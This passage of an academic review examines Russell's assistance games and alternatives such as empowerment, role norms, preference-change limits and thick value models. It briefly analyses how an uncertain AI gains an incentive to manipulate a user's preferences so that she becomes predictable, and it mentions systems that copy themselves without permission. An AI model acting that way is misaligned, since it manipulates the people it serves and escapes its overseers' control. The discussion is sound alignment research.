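Harriet can also be wrong about what she likes. She may be convinced that she dislikes green eggs and ham until someone slips some into her food and she loves it. Russell accepts that Robbie therefore cannot assume that her actions reflect accurate knowledge of her preferences. In doing so, he concedes that the knowledge assumption is false of real people. He suggests that some of her preferences rest on experience and others on prejudice, fear of the unknown or weak generalizations, and that a tactful robot could point this out. A machine could keep a record of what she has tried to help tell these preferences apart. That record would help less with the Amsterdam office workers, who had eaten plenty of fruit and chocolate and still mispredicted what they would want.

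### Two selves in cold water

Russell also discusses an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Participants held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. When asked to choose one trial to repeat, most picked the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman argues that people remember an experience mostly by its worst moment and its end, and largely neglect how long it lasted. Kahneman distinguishes an experiencing self, which feels each moment, from a remembering self, which makes the decisions.

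Russell replies that people don't have to value an experience by adding up its moments. Harriet might prefer pleasures of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to pleasures of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10, although the first total is 40 and the second is 50. He says that adding up rewards began as a mathematical convenience. He also suggests that the remembering self may be taking into account what a memory will be worth later.

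Letting θ rank whole experiences removes the contradiction but complicates the mathematics. An assistance game adds up a reward at every step, so the designer has to store the experience so far in the state and reward it as a whole. It is harder to decide whether a helper should give someone the extra 30 seconds of cold water. It should if her choice expresses what she values, but not if her memory has misled her. Kahneman calls the choice a mistake but also says that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want. Russell does not take a side on the cold water, though he thinks it would be absurd to make someone who prefers Pepsi drink Coke because her moment-by-moment pleasure readings were higher for Coke.

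### Preferences that change

Nobody today would want machines to enforce the preferences of ancient Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive. Russell says his three principles handle such changes "in a natural way", because they tell machines to learn the current preferences of current people. That may be true of the principles, but the mathematical game that formalizes them keeps θ, which represents the person's preferences, fixed.

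He separates preference change from preference update. In an update, Harriet learns more about what she already prefers. In a change, something other than evidence alters her preferences, such as drugs or brain surgery in extreme cases. But he allows that an update may also make weakly held preferences more definite, which puts some constructed preferences in the same category as discovered ones. The man choosing a grey for his hallway, for example, ends up with a more definite preference, but he has learned nothing that favoured one grey over the other.

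Russell finds two problems with preference change. First, patients often revise their wishes about treatment dramatically after they become seriously ill, and it is unclear whether doctors should follow the earlier wishes or the later ones. Second, it is hard to see why anyone would choose to change their preferences. If someone prefers A to B, an experience that reversed that preference would lead them to pick B, the option they now like less.

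He considers telling machines not to change people's preferences but rejects this as impossible, because machines affect people's experiences, and experiences affect what people want. Any useful robot is therefore likely to change its owner's preferences. He thus also concedes that the independence assumption is false.

Russell's "one possible solution" is for machines to learn people's meta-preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable, rather than which resulting preferences are. If Harriet says she wishes she wanted less cake, for example, she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference. Acceptable processes might include travelling, taking part in a lively intellectual community, or spending time alone to think. Russell calls these preference-neutral because the person does not expect them to move her preferences in any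 particular direction, though he admits that some people will strongly disagree with that description.

Whether a process is neutral depends on who predicts its effects. Suppose Harriet thinks a year in a monastery is equally likely to make her more religious or less, but Robbie has records of thousands of similar people and is 90 percent sure it would make her more religious. The year is neutral by her expectations but not by Robbie's. If Robbie can also choose among ten retreats that all look neutral to her, it can largely decide what she comes to value without violating her meta-preferences, so they protect her less as its predictions improve.

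### Obvious choices

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from her mistakes. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell said this did not worry him. He thinks the word "preference" loses its meaning if one can claim that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing excellent moves, and even celebrated his wins by mistake. Russell would instead assume minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the right choice when it is obvious. On that assumption, someone who picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money, and a machine can work from such easy cases towards harder ones.

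This assumption rules out the Kasparov story and the office worker who always wants whatever she turns down. But it doesn't settle whether the office worker who orders fruit and later takes chocolate is a poor planner or weak-willed, because her two decisions contradict each other and both are easy enough to count as obvious.

Minimal rationality could even make matters worse for someone who is wrong about their own preferences, θ. If Harriet is convinced that she hates durian, refusing it takes no calculation, so a machine would treat the refusal as especially reliable. But the ease of the choice is good evidence only that she has not miscalculated, and much weaker evidence that she is right about disliking it.

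### Where the proponents differ

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) is more guarded than Russell. He describes the original game as a model of a fully informed person whose utility never changes, and warns that its solutions are not robust when the person is still learning what they like. This does not contradict Russell, who was writing about algorithms that allow for learning.

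He also shows that a robot can misunderstand a person even when she reports her experience perfectly. Suppose one coffee pleases her 80 percent of the time and another 50 percent. She asks for the same coffee after a good cup and the other coffee after a bad one. If the robot takes a request for the same coffee to mean the cup was bad, and a request for the other to mean it was good, it concludes that the first coffee pleases her 20 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. It then settles on the second, which she likes less.

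Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Hadfield-Menell holds that a machine cannot learn goals from behaviour without added assumptions. His agenda for future work includes changing preferences, individual inconsistency, and finding the least that a person must know and be able to communicate for value alignment to be "well-defined and feasible". This last item is a larger concession than any passage about durian in *Human Compatible*, because it leaves open whether the problem has a solution for people who know too little.

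Rohin Shah (2019), then a graduate student at Russell's research centre, reviewed the book in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He agreed with much of it but thought that a model relating preferences to behaviour would be "extremely hard to get completely right". Designers might be able to correct mistakes in the model as they appear, because an uncertain machine lets people shut it down, but Shah was not sure this would be enough. This fallback is also partly circular, because the machine will accept a shutdown only if its model of a person's mistakes includes the possibility that the person is right to object.

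According to Shah, Russell's answer to fully updated deference is that a machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It would begin with simple hypotheses about θ and add more complicated ones whenever the simple ones explained the data badly. This could help with the woman who refuses to stay at her former husband's hotel, because after several refusals that no candidate reward function predicted, Rob would start to look for a missing feature.

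The same method would not help the woman who is wrong about paperclips, because the simple hypothesis that she is right fits her behaviour perfectly, so the machine would never add another. Shah acknowledges that the method might need too much computation and that how it would handle changing preferences is unclear. He reports that Russell wants more research on both problems.

Russell treats change as a larger problem in his later statements than he did in the book. In *If We Succeed*, he asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time, but does not answer. He also gives a reason not to freeze preferences. Newborn babies have nothing like adult preferences, so nobody could acquire values without changing. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he called plasticity one of the major philosophical problems and reported some progress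 towards understanding it. That year, he and his colleagues found fault with all eight of their objectives for preferences that change. He also said that researchers still need to understand how real people fall short of rationality.

The table sorts the difficulties by the kind of reply they have received.

| Difficulty | Reply | Supporting statement |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know her preference yet | Answered within the model | Russell: she and the robot can learn together |
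| She is wrong about her preference | Conceded, with no general method | Russell: her actions may not reflect accurate knowledge |
| She has no definite preference between two options | Answered by reinterpreting θ | Russell: she would have one after seeing both lives in full |
| Her experience and her memory disagree | Answered by reinterpreting θ | Russell: value need not be a sum of moments |
| Her preferences change over time | Conceded, and which ones count left open | Russell: the person of 2022, of 2035 or an average? |
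| The machine changes her preferences | Conceded as unavoidable, with the remedy left open | Russell: meta-preferences are one possible solution |
| Her behaviour fits opposite goals | Partly answered by an added assumption | Future of Life Institute interview: people get obvious choices right |

### Does uncertainty about θ cover human error?

The main defence of assistance games treats human ignorance as a reason to use them. In the podcast, Russell says that nobody could build the right objective into a machine, partly because people do not know their own preferences, so the machine has to remain uncertain. Ignorance is a good reason not to give a machine a fixed objective, but it doesn't follow that an uncertain machine will allow for people's mistakes.

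Suppose two robots both assign a 50 percent chance to Harriet liking durian, which she has never tried. She is offered some and refuses. The first robot assumes that she knows her taste and gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, so it lowers its estimate to 5 percent. The second assumes that 80 percent of people who have never tried durian refuse it, whatever their taste, so its estimate stays at 50 percent. If a first taste is worth −1 point to her when she dislikes it and 10 points, through later meals, when she likes it, then suggesting one is worth −0.45 points by the first robot's estimate and 4.5 by the second's. Both robots started out equally uncertain about her taste, so the difference comes entirely from how they model her answers.

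A machine that allows for a lot of human error can also do harm if its model leaves out a relevant feature, as Rob's left out emissions. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a coffee robot whose model leaves out its owner's calorie budget treats her occasional choice of a light drink as a mistake and stops making light drinks.

Uncertainty about θ fully covers only one of the five ways people can fail to fit the model, the case where they do not yet know what they want, and only if the machine also models how they learn. It covers misjudgment when a new experience can expose the mistake, as tasting durian would, but not when the person can make the decision only once. It does not cover constructed preferences, because there is no θ to be uncertain about before the person chooses.

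Drift is easier to handle if the designer lets θ change over time. Suppose a woman picks loud concerts twenty times in a row and then starts picking quiet dinners, and that she chooses against her taste 20 percent of the time. A machine that assumes θ is fixed needs twenty quiet dinners to return to even odds. A machine that assumes a 5 percent chance of a change in taste between one choice and the next needs only two to infer that she probably prefers quiet dinners. It will also more often mistake two slips in a row for a change in taste. But tracking her taste does not settle whether the machine should buy her the ten-year concert pass that she wants now and will probably regret.

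A machine's uncertainty about what a person wants does not stop it from changing what she wants, and can give it an incentive to do so. If her taste in films varies unpredictably from evening to evening, a machine choosing between two kinds will be right half the time and earn an average of 0.5 points an evening. If it can train her to want the same kind every night, it will earn a full point each time. Russell says social media algorithms work the same way, making users more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. An assistance game rules this out only by assuming that the person's preferences, θ, cannot change, or by adding a rule against changing them.

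### Provable under which assumptions?

In *If We Succeed*, Russell reports that a robot solving an assistance game has "nonnegative value to humans" under certain assumptions about its prior. The robot picks the plan with the highest expected value, so if doing nothing is an option, the plan it picks has at least as high an expected value as doing nothing. If the robot's beliefs are correct, the person is on average no worse off than if it had done nothing.

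A standard bound gives the cost of wrong beliefs. Let B be the difference in value between the best possible outcome and the worst, and let ε be the largest error in any probability that the robot assigns to statements about θ and what will happen. Then

E[value with the robot] ≥ E[value if it does nothing] − 2Bε.

The robot chose its plan by comparing two expected values, each of which can be wrong by at most Bε, so its average loss is at most 2Bε. If outcomes range from 0 to 100, designers can promise an average loss of no more than 1 point only if they know that ε is at most 0.5 percent.

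Proponents cannot measure ε by watching people, because θ is part of it. Suppose the robot is certain that the office worker is weak-willed and wants fruit, when she is a poor planner who wants chocolate. It predicts everything she does correctly, yet ε is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. This inability to test the assumption is the main difference from aviation and nuclear power, which Russell holds up as models for AI. Aircraft engineers also rely on assumptions, but they can load a wing until it breaks, while no comparable test would show whether the office worker wanted the fruit.

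Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's centre, gives the critics' case in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019). He objects that the approach needs several components all to be right enough, including the model of the person's mistakes, the account of her beliefs, and the machine's way of identifying the person it should serve. If there were five such components, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right enough, the chance that all five were would be only 59 percent. He doesn't object to unsolved problems in themselves, since a research programme exists to solve them. He would prefer designs in which an error makes the machine less useful without turning it against people.

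Defenders can reply that a conditional theorem is still worth having because it identifies the assumptions that matter. Researchers can then weaken those assumptions one at a time, as Russell proposed in 2017 and as the assistive bandit paper did with the assumption that people know what they want. Shah adds that predicting the worst outcomes means assuming designers will fail to write even a reasonable prior, which he considers quite a strong claim. This is a good reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it helps less with ordinary assistance, where a roughly correct machine may still misjudge whether someone wants to emigrate.

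In the 2024 talk, Russell describes the aim as a mathematical problem that is guaranteed to leave people happy with the result, however well the machine solves it. Bob would be happy with the result once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Russell also says that machines must not satisfy preferences by manipulating them, so the guarantee requires a definition of manipulation as well as of θ. "Provably beneficial" can then mean only that a machine benefits people by the standard its designers chose for θ, if those people err and change in the ways the proof assumes.

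Russell also proposes a more modest use of proof. He says safety is too general and context-dependent to define, so regulators should require developers to prove that their systems will not cross specific red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Such a proof needs a model of the machine and its surroundings but no θ, so it holds even if Harriet has no idea what she wants. But it guarantees far less, because an assistant that never breaks into a computer can still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

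## What could replace a fixed reward that the human knows?

A ban on breaking into computers doesn't help an assistant choose someone's snack. On Monday, the office worker told her assistant to refuse her chocolate on Friday, but on Friday she asks for some. In an assistance game, the right snack is the one that ranks higher under θ, but her two instructions conflict on which one that is. Researchers have proposed four other things for an assistant to go by: the options she has, the standards of a good assistant, limits on how far it may change her, and the reasons behind her requests.

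### Counting options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's control over her surroundings without guessing her goal. They measured control by empowerment, a quantity from information theory:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is a sequence of actions she could take from state s, and S′ is the state she ends up in. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much her actions determine that state, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

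In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. With every door shut, the person can only stay where she is, and her empowerment is 0 bits. Opening door C gives her two possible outcomes, or 1 bit, and opening B as well, which leads to a different room, gives her three, or 1.58 bits. Opening A and D adds nothing, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same room as C.

The formula contains no θ, so it doesn't matter whether she knows θ or whether it even exists. But the designer still has to judge that options are worth having and decide which states count as different. The formula also doesn't account for how much a choice matters, so choosing among sixteen ice creams is worth 4 bits and choosing whether to keep a job is worth 1.

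Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move them. When blocks surrounded her in the centre, the results over 100 trials were:

| Assistant | She reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers her goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
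| Infers her goal from all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes her empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the human's goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the block stayed there. Empowerment avoided this failure but took longer.

In a user study, 20 people flew a simulated lunar lander with two kinds of software copilot, which could override their controls but could not see the landing site. Both copilots earned reward for landing, and one also earned a small bonus for empowerment, which here meant keeping the lander easy to control. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the landing. The study shows that empowerment can supplement a goal, but not that it can replace one.

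### Later results and failures

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found that the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random once the grid held more blocks. They replaced it with effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves. In a cramped kitchen in *Overcooked*, their assistant scored 91 points when paired with a program that imitated human players. A random assistant scored 69, one that inferred rewards 39, and one using the older method 5. They did not test their assistant with real people.

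They also proved a link between effective empowerment E and reward. If the person is noisily rational, every state is reachable and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where β is her rationality, e is about 2.718, and J is her average reward over a prior that treats every way of dividing reward among the states as equally likely. J is what an assistance game would maximize under that prior if the machine kept no memory of her behaviour. Empowerment therefore puts a floor under the average result for people who might want anything at all, but it guarantees little to a woman who wants one particular thing. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child. The child will leave them fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant should not discourage them for that reason.

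Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to the grid and generated 400 random layouts. Compared with an assistant that acted randomly, one that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander less empowered in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on its abilities. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 percent, and the rate was highest when it could freeze the bystander.

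In one layout, the empowering assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him did nothing for the user. The second case counts as a loss only in comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes have freed him by accident, and he was no worse off than with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had lowered it, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned less reward.

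The two definitions of empowerment can give opposite answers for the office worker. Suppose only the snack she ends up with matters. Under the 2020 definition, she has 1 bit of empowerment on Friday if the assistant will bring whatever she asks for, and 0 bits if it will bring only fruit, so the assistant should bring the chocolate.

Effective empowerment depends on her habits. Suppose she gives the Monday order in a random half of weeks and asks for chocolate every Friday. If the assistant follows the Friday request, she gets chocolate every week, so her actions on either day make no difference and the total is 0 bits. If it follows the Monday order, whether she gave that order determines what she eats, and the total is 1 bit. The assistant should therefore refuse the Friday request. But if she asked for chocolate on only a random half of Fridays, following the Friday request would give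 1 bit and following the Monday order 0.81, so the assistant should bring the chocolate. None of these figures depends on how much she cares about either snack.

### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine follow the norms that suit its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant does not assume it knows exactly what a user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best. It recognizes that her values can matter more than her latest request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating her. It may also refuse to help her harm other people.

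This approach does not assume that a complete θ exists, since an assistant can be honest with someone who has not ranked every outcome. The assistant still has to learn that person's preferences to be useful, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep that separate from learning how to help. They point out that companies already train chatbots partly in this way, because people who rate answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they want it for themselves. This shows that training on role-based standards is practical, but not that it resolves conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes.

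Deciding what the role requires is a value judgement. A waiter would bring the office worker her chocolate, but a personal trainer she had hired to be strict would refuse. The ideal of a good assistant supports both responses, because a good assistant respects her autonomy and also puts her values ahead of her immediate requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to settle such standards collectively, and they would base norms on agreement among the people affected instead of adding up everyone's preferences.

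In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a machine might identify norms. It could look for shared behaviour that individual desires do not explain, or it could simulate bargaining among those affected and look for a rule they would all accept. The first method could pick up a bad custom as easily as a good one. The second depends on predicting what people would agree to.

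People might agree, for example, that an assistant should remind the office worker of her Monday order, wait ten minutes, and then bring whatever she still wants. To follow this rule, the assistant needs to know only what she asked for and when. She would also know on Monday how much her order would protect her.

### Limits on changing a person

Ten-minute waits might eventually cure her of wanting chocolate at all, and a rule about single requests doesn't settle whether that would be acceptable. *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes five constraints on such changes. Their model drops the assumptions that θ is fixed and that the machine cannot affect it. At each time t, θₜ has four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The constraints are:

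- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back with the preferences she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must stay close to what they would have become under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not grow on average.
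- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

The first four have formulas. For bounded influence, the distance from the baseline at time t is

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ] under the policy, E[θₜ] under the baseline),

where d is a measure of distance. The sum of all the Δₜ must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δₜ may exceed a limit δ.

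Kanwal and Tran mean δ to control the speed of change, but it limits how far she can end up from the baseline, however slowly she gets there. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. Let θ run from 0 for someone who only wants chocolate to 1 for someone who only wants fruit. If the assistant moves her from 0.2 to 0.5 for good, this uses up 0.3 of the budget at every step, even after the assistant has stopped trying to influence her. And because Δₜ compares averages, an assistant equally likely to move someone from 0.5 to 0 or to 1 would seem to have no influence. Comparing whole distributions would fix this last problem.

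In the snack example, the constraints favour different actions. Her Monday order probably reflects her identity or values and her Friday request her momentary wants, so inner coherence favours helping her keep her commitment. Empowerment favours letting her choose if the assistant is unsure. Reflective endorsement may depend on whether she judges the outcome that same evening or a month later. Epistemic integrity at least forbids the assistant from falsely telling her that chocolate is bad for her heart. The overall answer depends on the limits, which the paper does not specify.

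Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction, discrimination or violence. If the office worker had a binge-eating disorder, the baseline would be the course of the disorder without help, and every step towards recovery would count as influence. They suggest that the right baseline varies, and that an educational program, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. Someone then has to judge which preferences are harmful and which baseline is fair. Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as one possible set of normative choices, and they report no experiments.

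### Reasons behind a request

An assistant might not have to choose between Monday and Friday if it knew why the office worker gave her first order. Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems need "thick models of value", which record why people care about things and how their values fit together. These models should also separate values from passing tastes, addictions and social pressure. The proposal drops the assumption that a single reward number can express everything a person wants.

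The method they describe in most detail is moral graph elicitation, which one of them, Oliver Klingefjord, developed with colleagues. It defines a value as something a person attends to when making a choice, and not merely as a means to something else. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they attended to things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. These judgements formed a graph that ranked the values.

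According to Edelman and colleagues, 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but not that an assistant guided by the results would serve them better. The interviews might also help create the values they record.

Edelman and colleagues give the example of a user who says she is interested in healthy living. An assistant might find out that she cares more about vitality and joy in physical activity than about improving her test results. If the office worker gave her Monday order because chocolate makes her sluggish in afternoon meetings, the assistant could bring her some after the meetings. If she gave it only because coworkers had teased her about her weight, the order might not express any value of hers.

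Knowing her reasons helps less if she wants to be alert and also craves chocolate just before a meeting. The assistant would have to decide whether enjoying chocolate is a value or only a taste, and many people think that enjoying food is part of living well. Edelman and colleagues suggest several tests for whether something is a value and whether one value improves on another. For instance, if honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener may be a better value than either because it explains when each should come first. These tests can guide the judgement, but someone still has to make it. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

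### Constraints inside an assistance game

| Alternative | What the assistant does on Friday | What it must know about her | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Depends on the definition and her habits | What she can do, and for the effective version how she behaves | Simulations and a study with 20 people |
| Role-based norms | Follows the agreed rule | Her instructions, and her preferences where the rule leaves room | Proposed for assistants, though chatbot training already uses similar standards |
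| Constructive Alignment | Depends on the limits | Her layered preferences, her beliefs and how both change | Proposed only |
| Thick models of value | Considers why she gave the order | Her values and the reasons for them | Interviews about values, but no test of an assistant like this one |

Designers would not have to abandon assistance games to use some of these ideas. They could let the machine maximize the expected shared reward, but only with policies π that satisfy extra constraints:

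maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴹₜ; θ)] subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ cᵢ for every i.

Norms that forbid particular actions are the easiest to add to the game. The designer removes those actions from Aᴹ, and the game still reduces to a one-player problem as long as both players can see what is forbidden. For the ten-minute rule, the state would also have to record the Monday order and the time of the Friday request.

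A limit on influence would have no effect in the original game, because θ cannot change there, so every policy would satisfy the limit. The designer would first have to let θ change, as in a DR-MDP, while keeping the machine uncertain about θ. Thick models would change the reward function itself, and would fit only if the human is willing to trade her reasons off against one another.

Empowerment could serve as a minimum that the assistant must maintain. Suppose the office worker must have at least 1 bit of choice on Friday. The assistant might satisfy this by offering her two kinds of apple. To rule that out, the designer would have to specify that fruit and chocolate are the options that matter, which reintroduces a small model of what she wants.

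With that correction, the constraint would protect her choice even if the assistant became certain that she was wrong. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure that fruit is better for her, and that the better snack is worth 1 point and the other 0. By its own estimate, bringing the chocolate she asks for gives her 0.9 points less on average than bringing fruit. The constraint requires it to bring the chocolate anyway. This protects her if the assistant has misunderstood her, but makes her worse off if it is right.

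The assistant also cannot correct a constraint by learning more about θ. If on Wednesday the office worker starts taking a medicine that makes chocolate dangerous for her, and forgets about it by Friday, the assistant would still have to bring the chocolate unless the designer had allowed for such a case.
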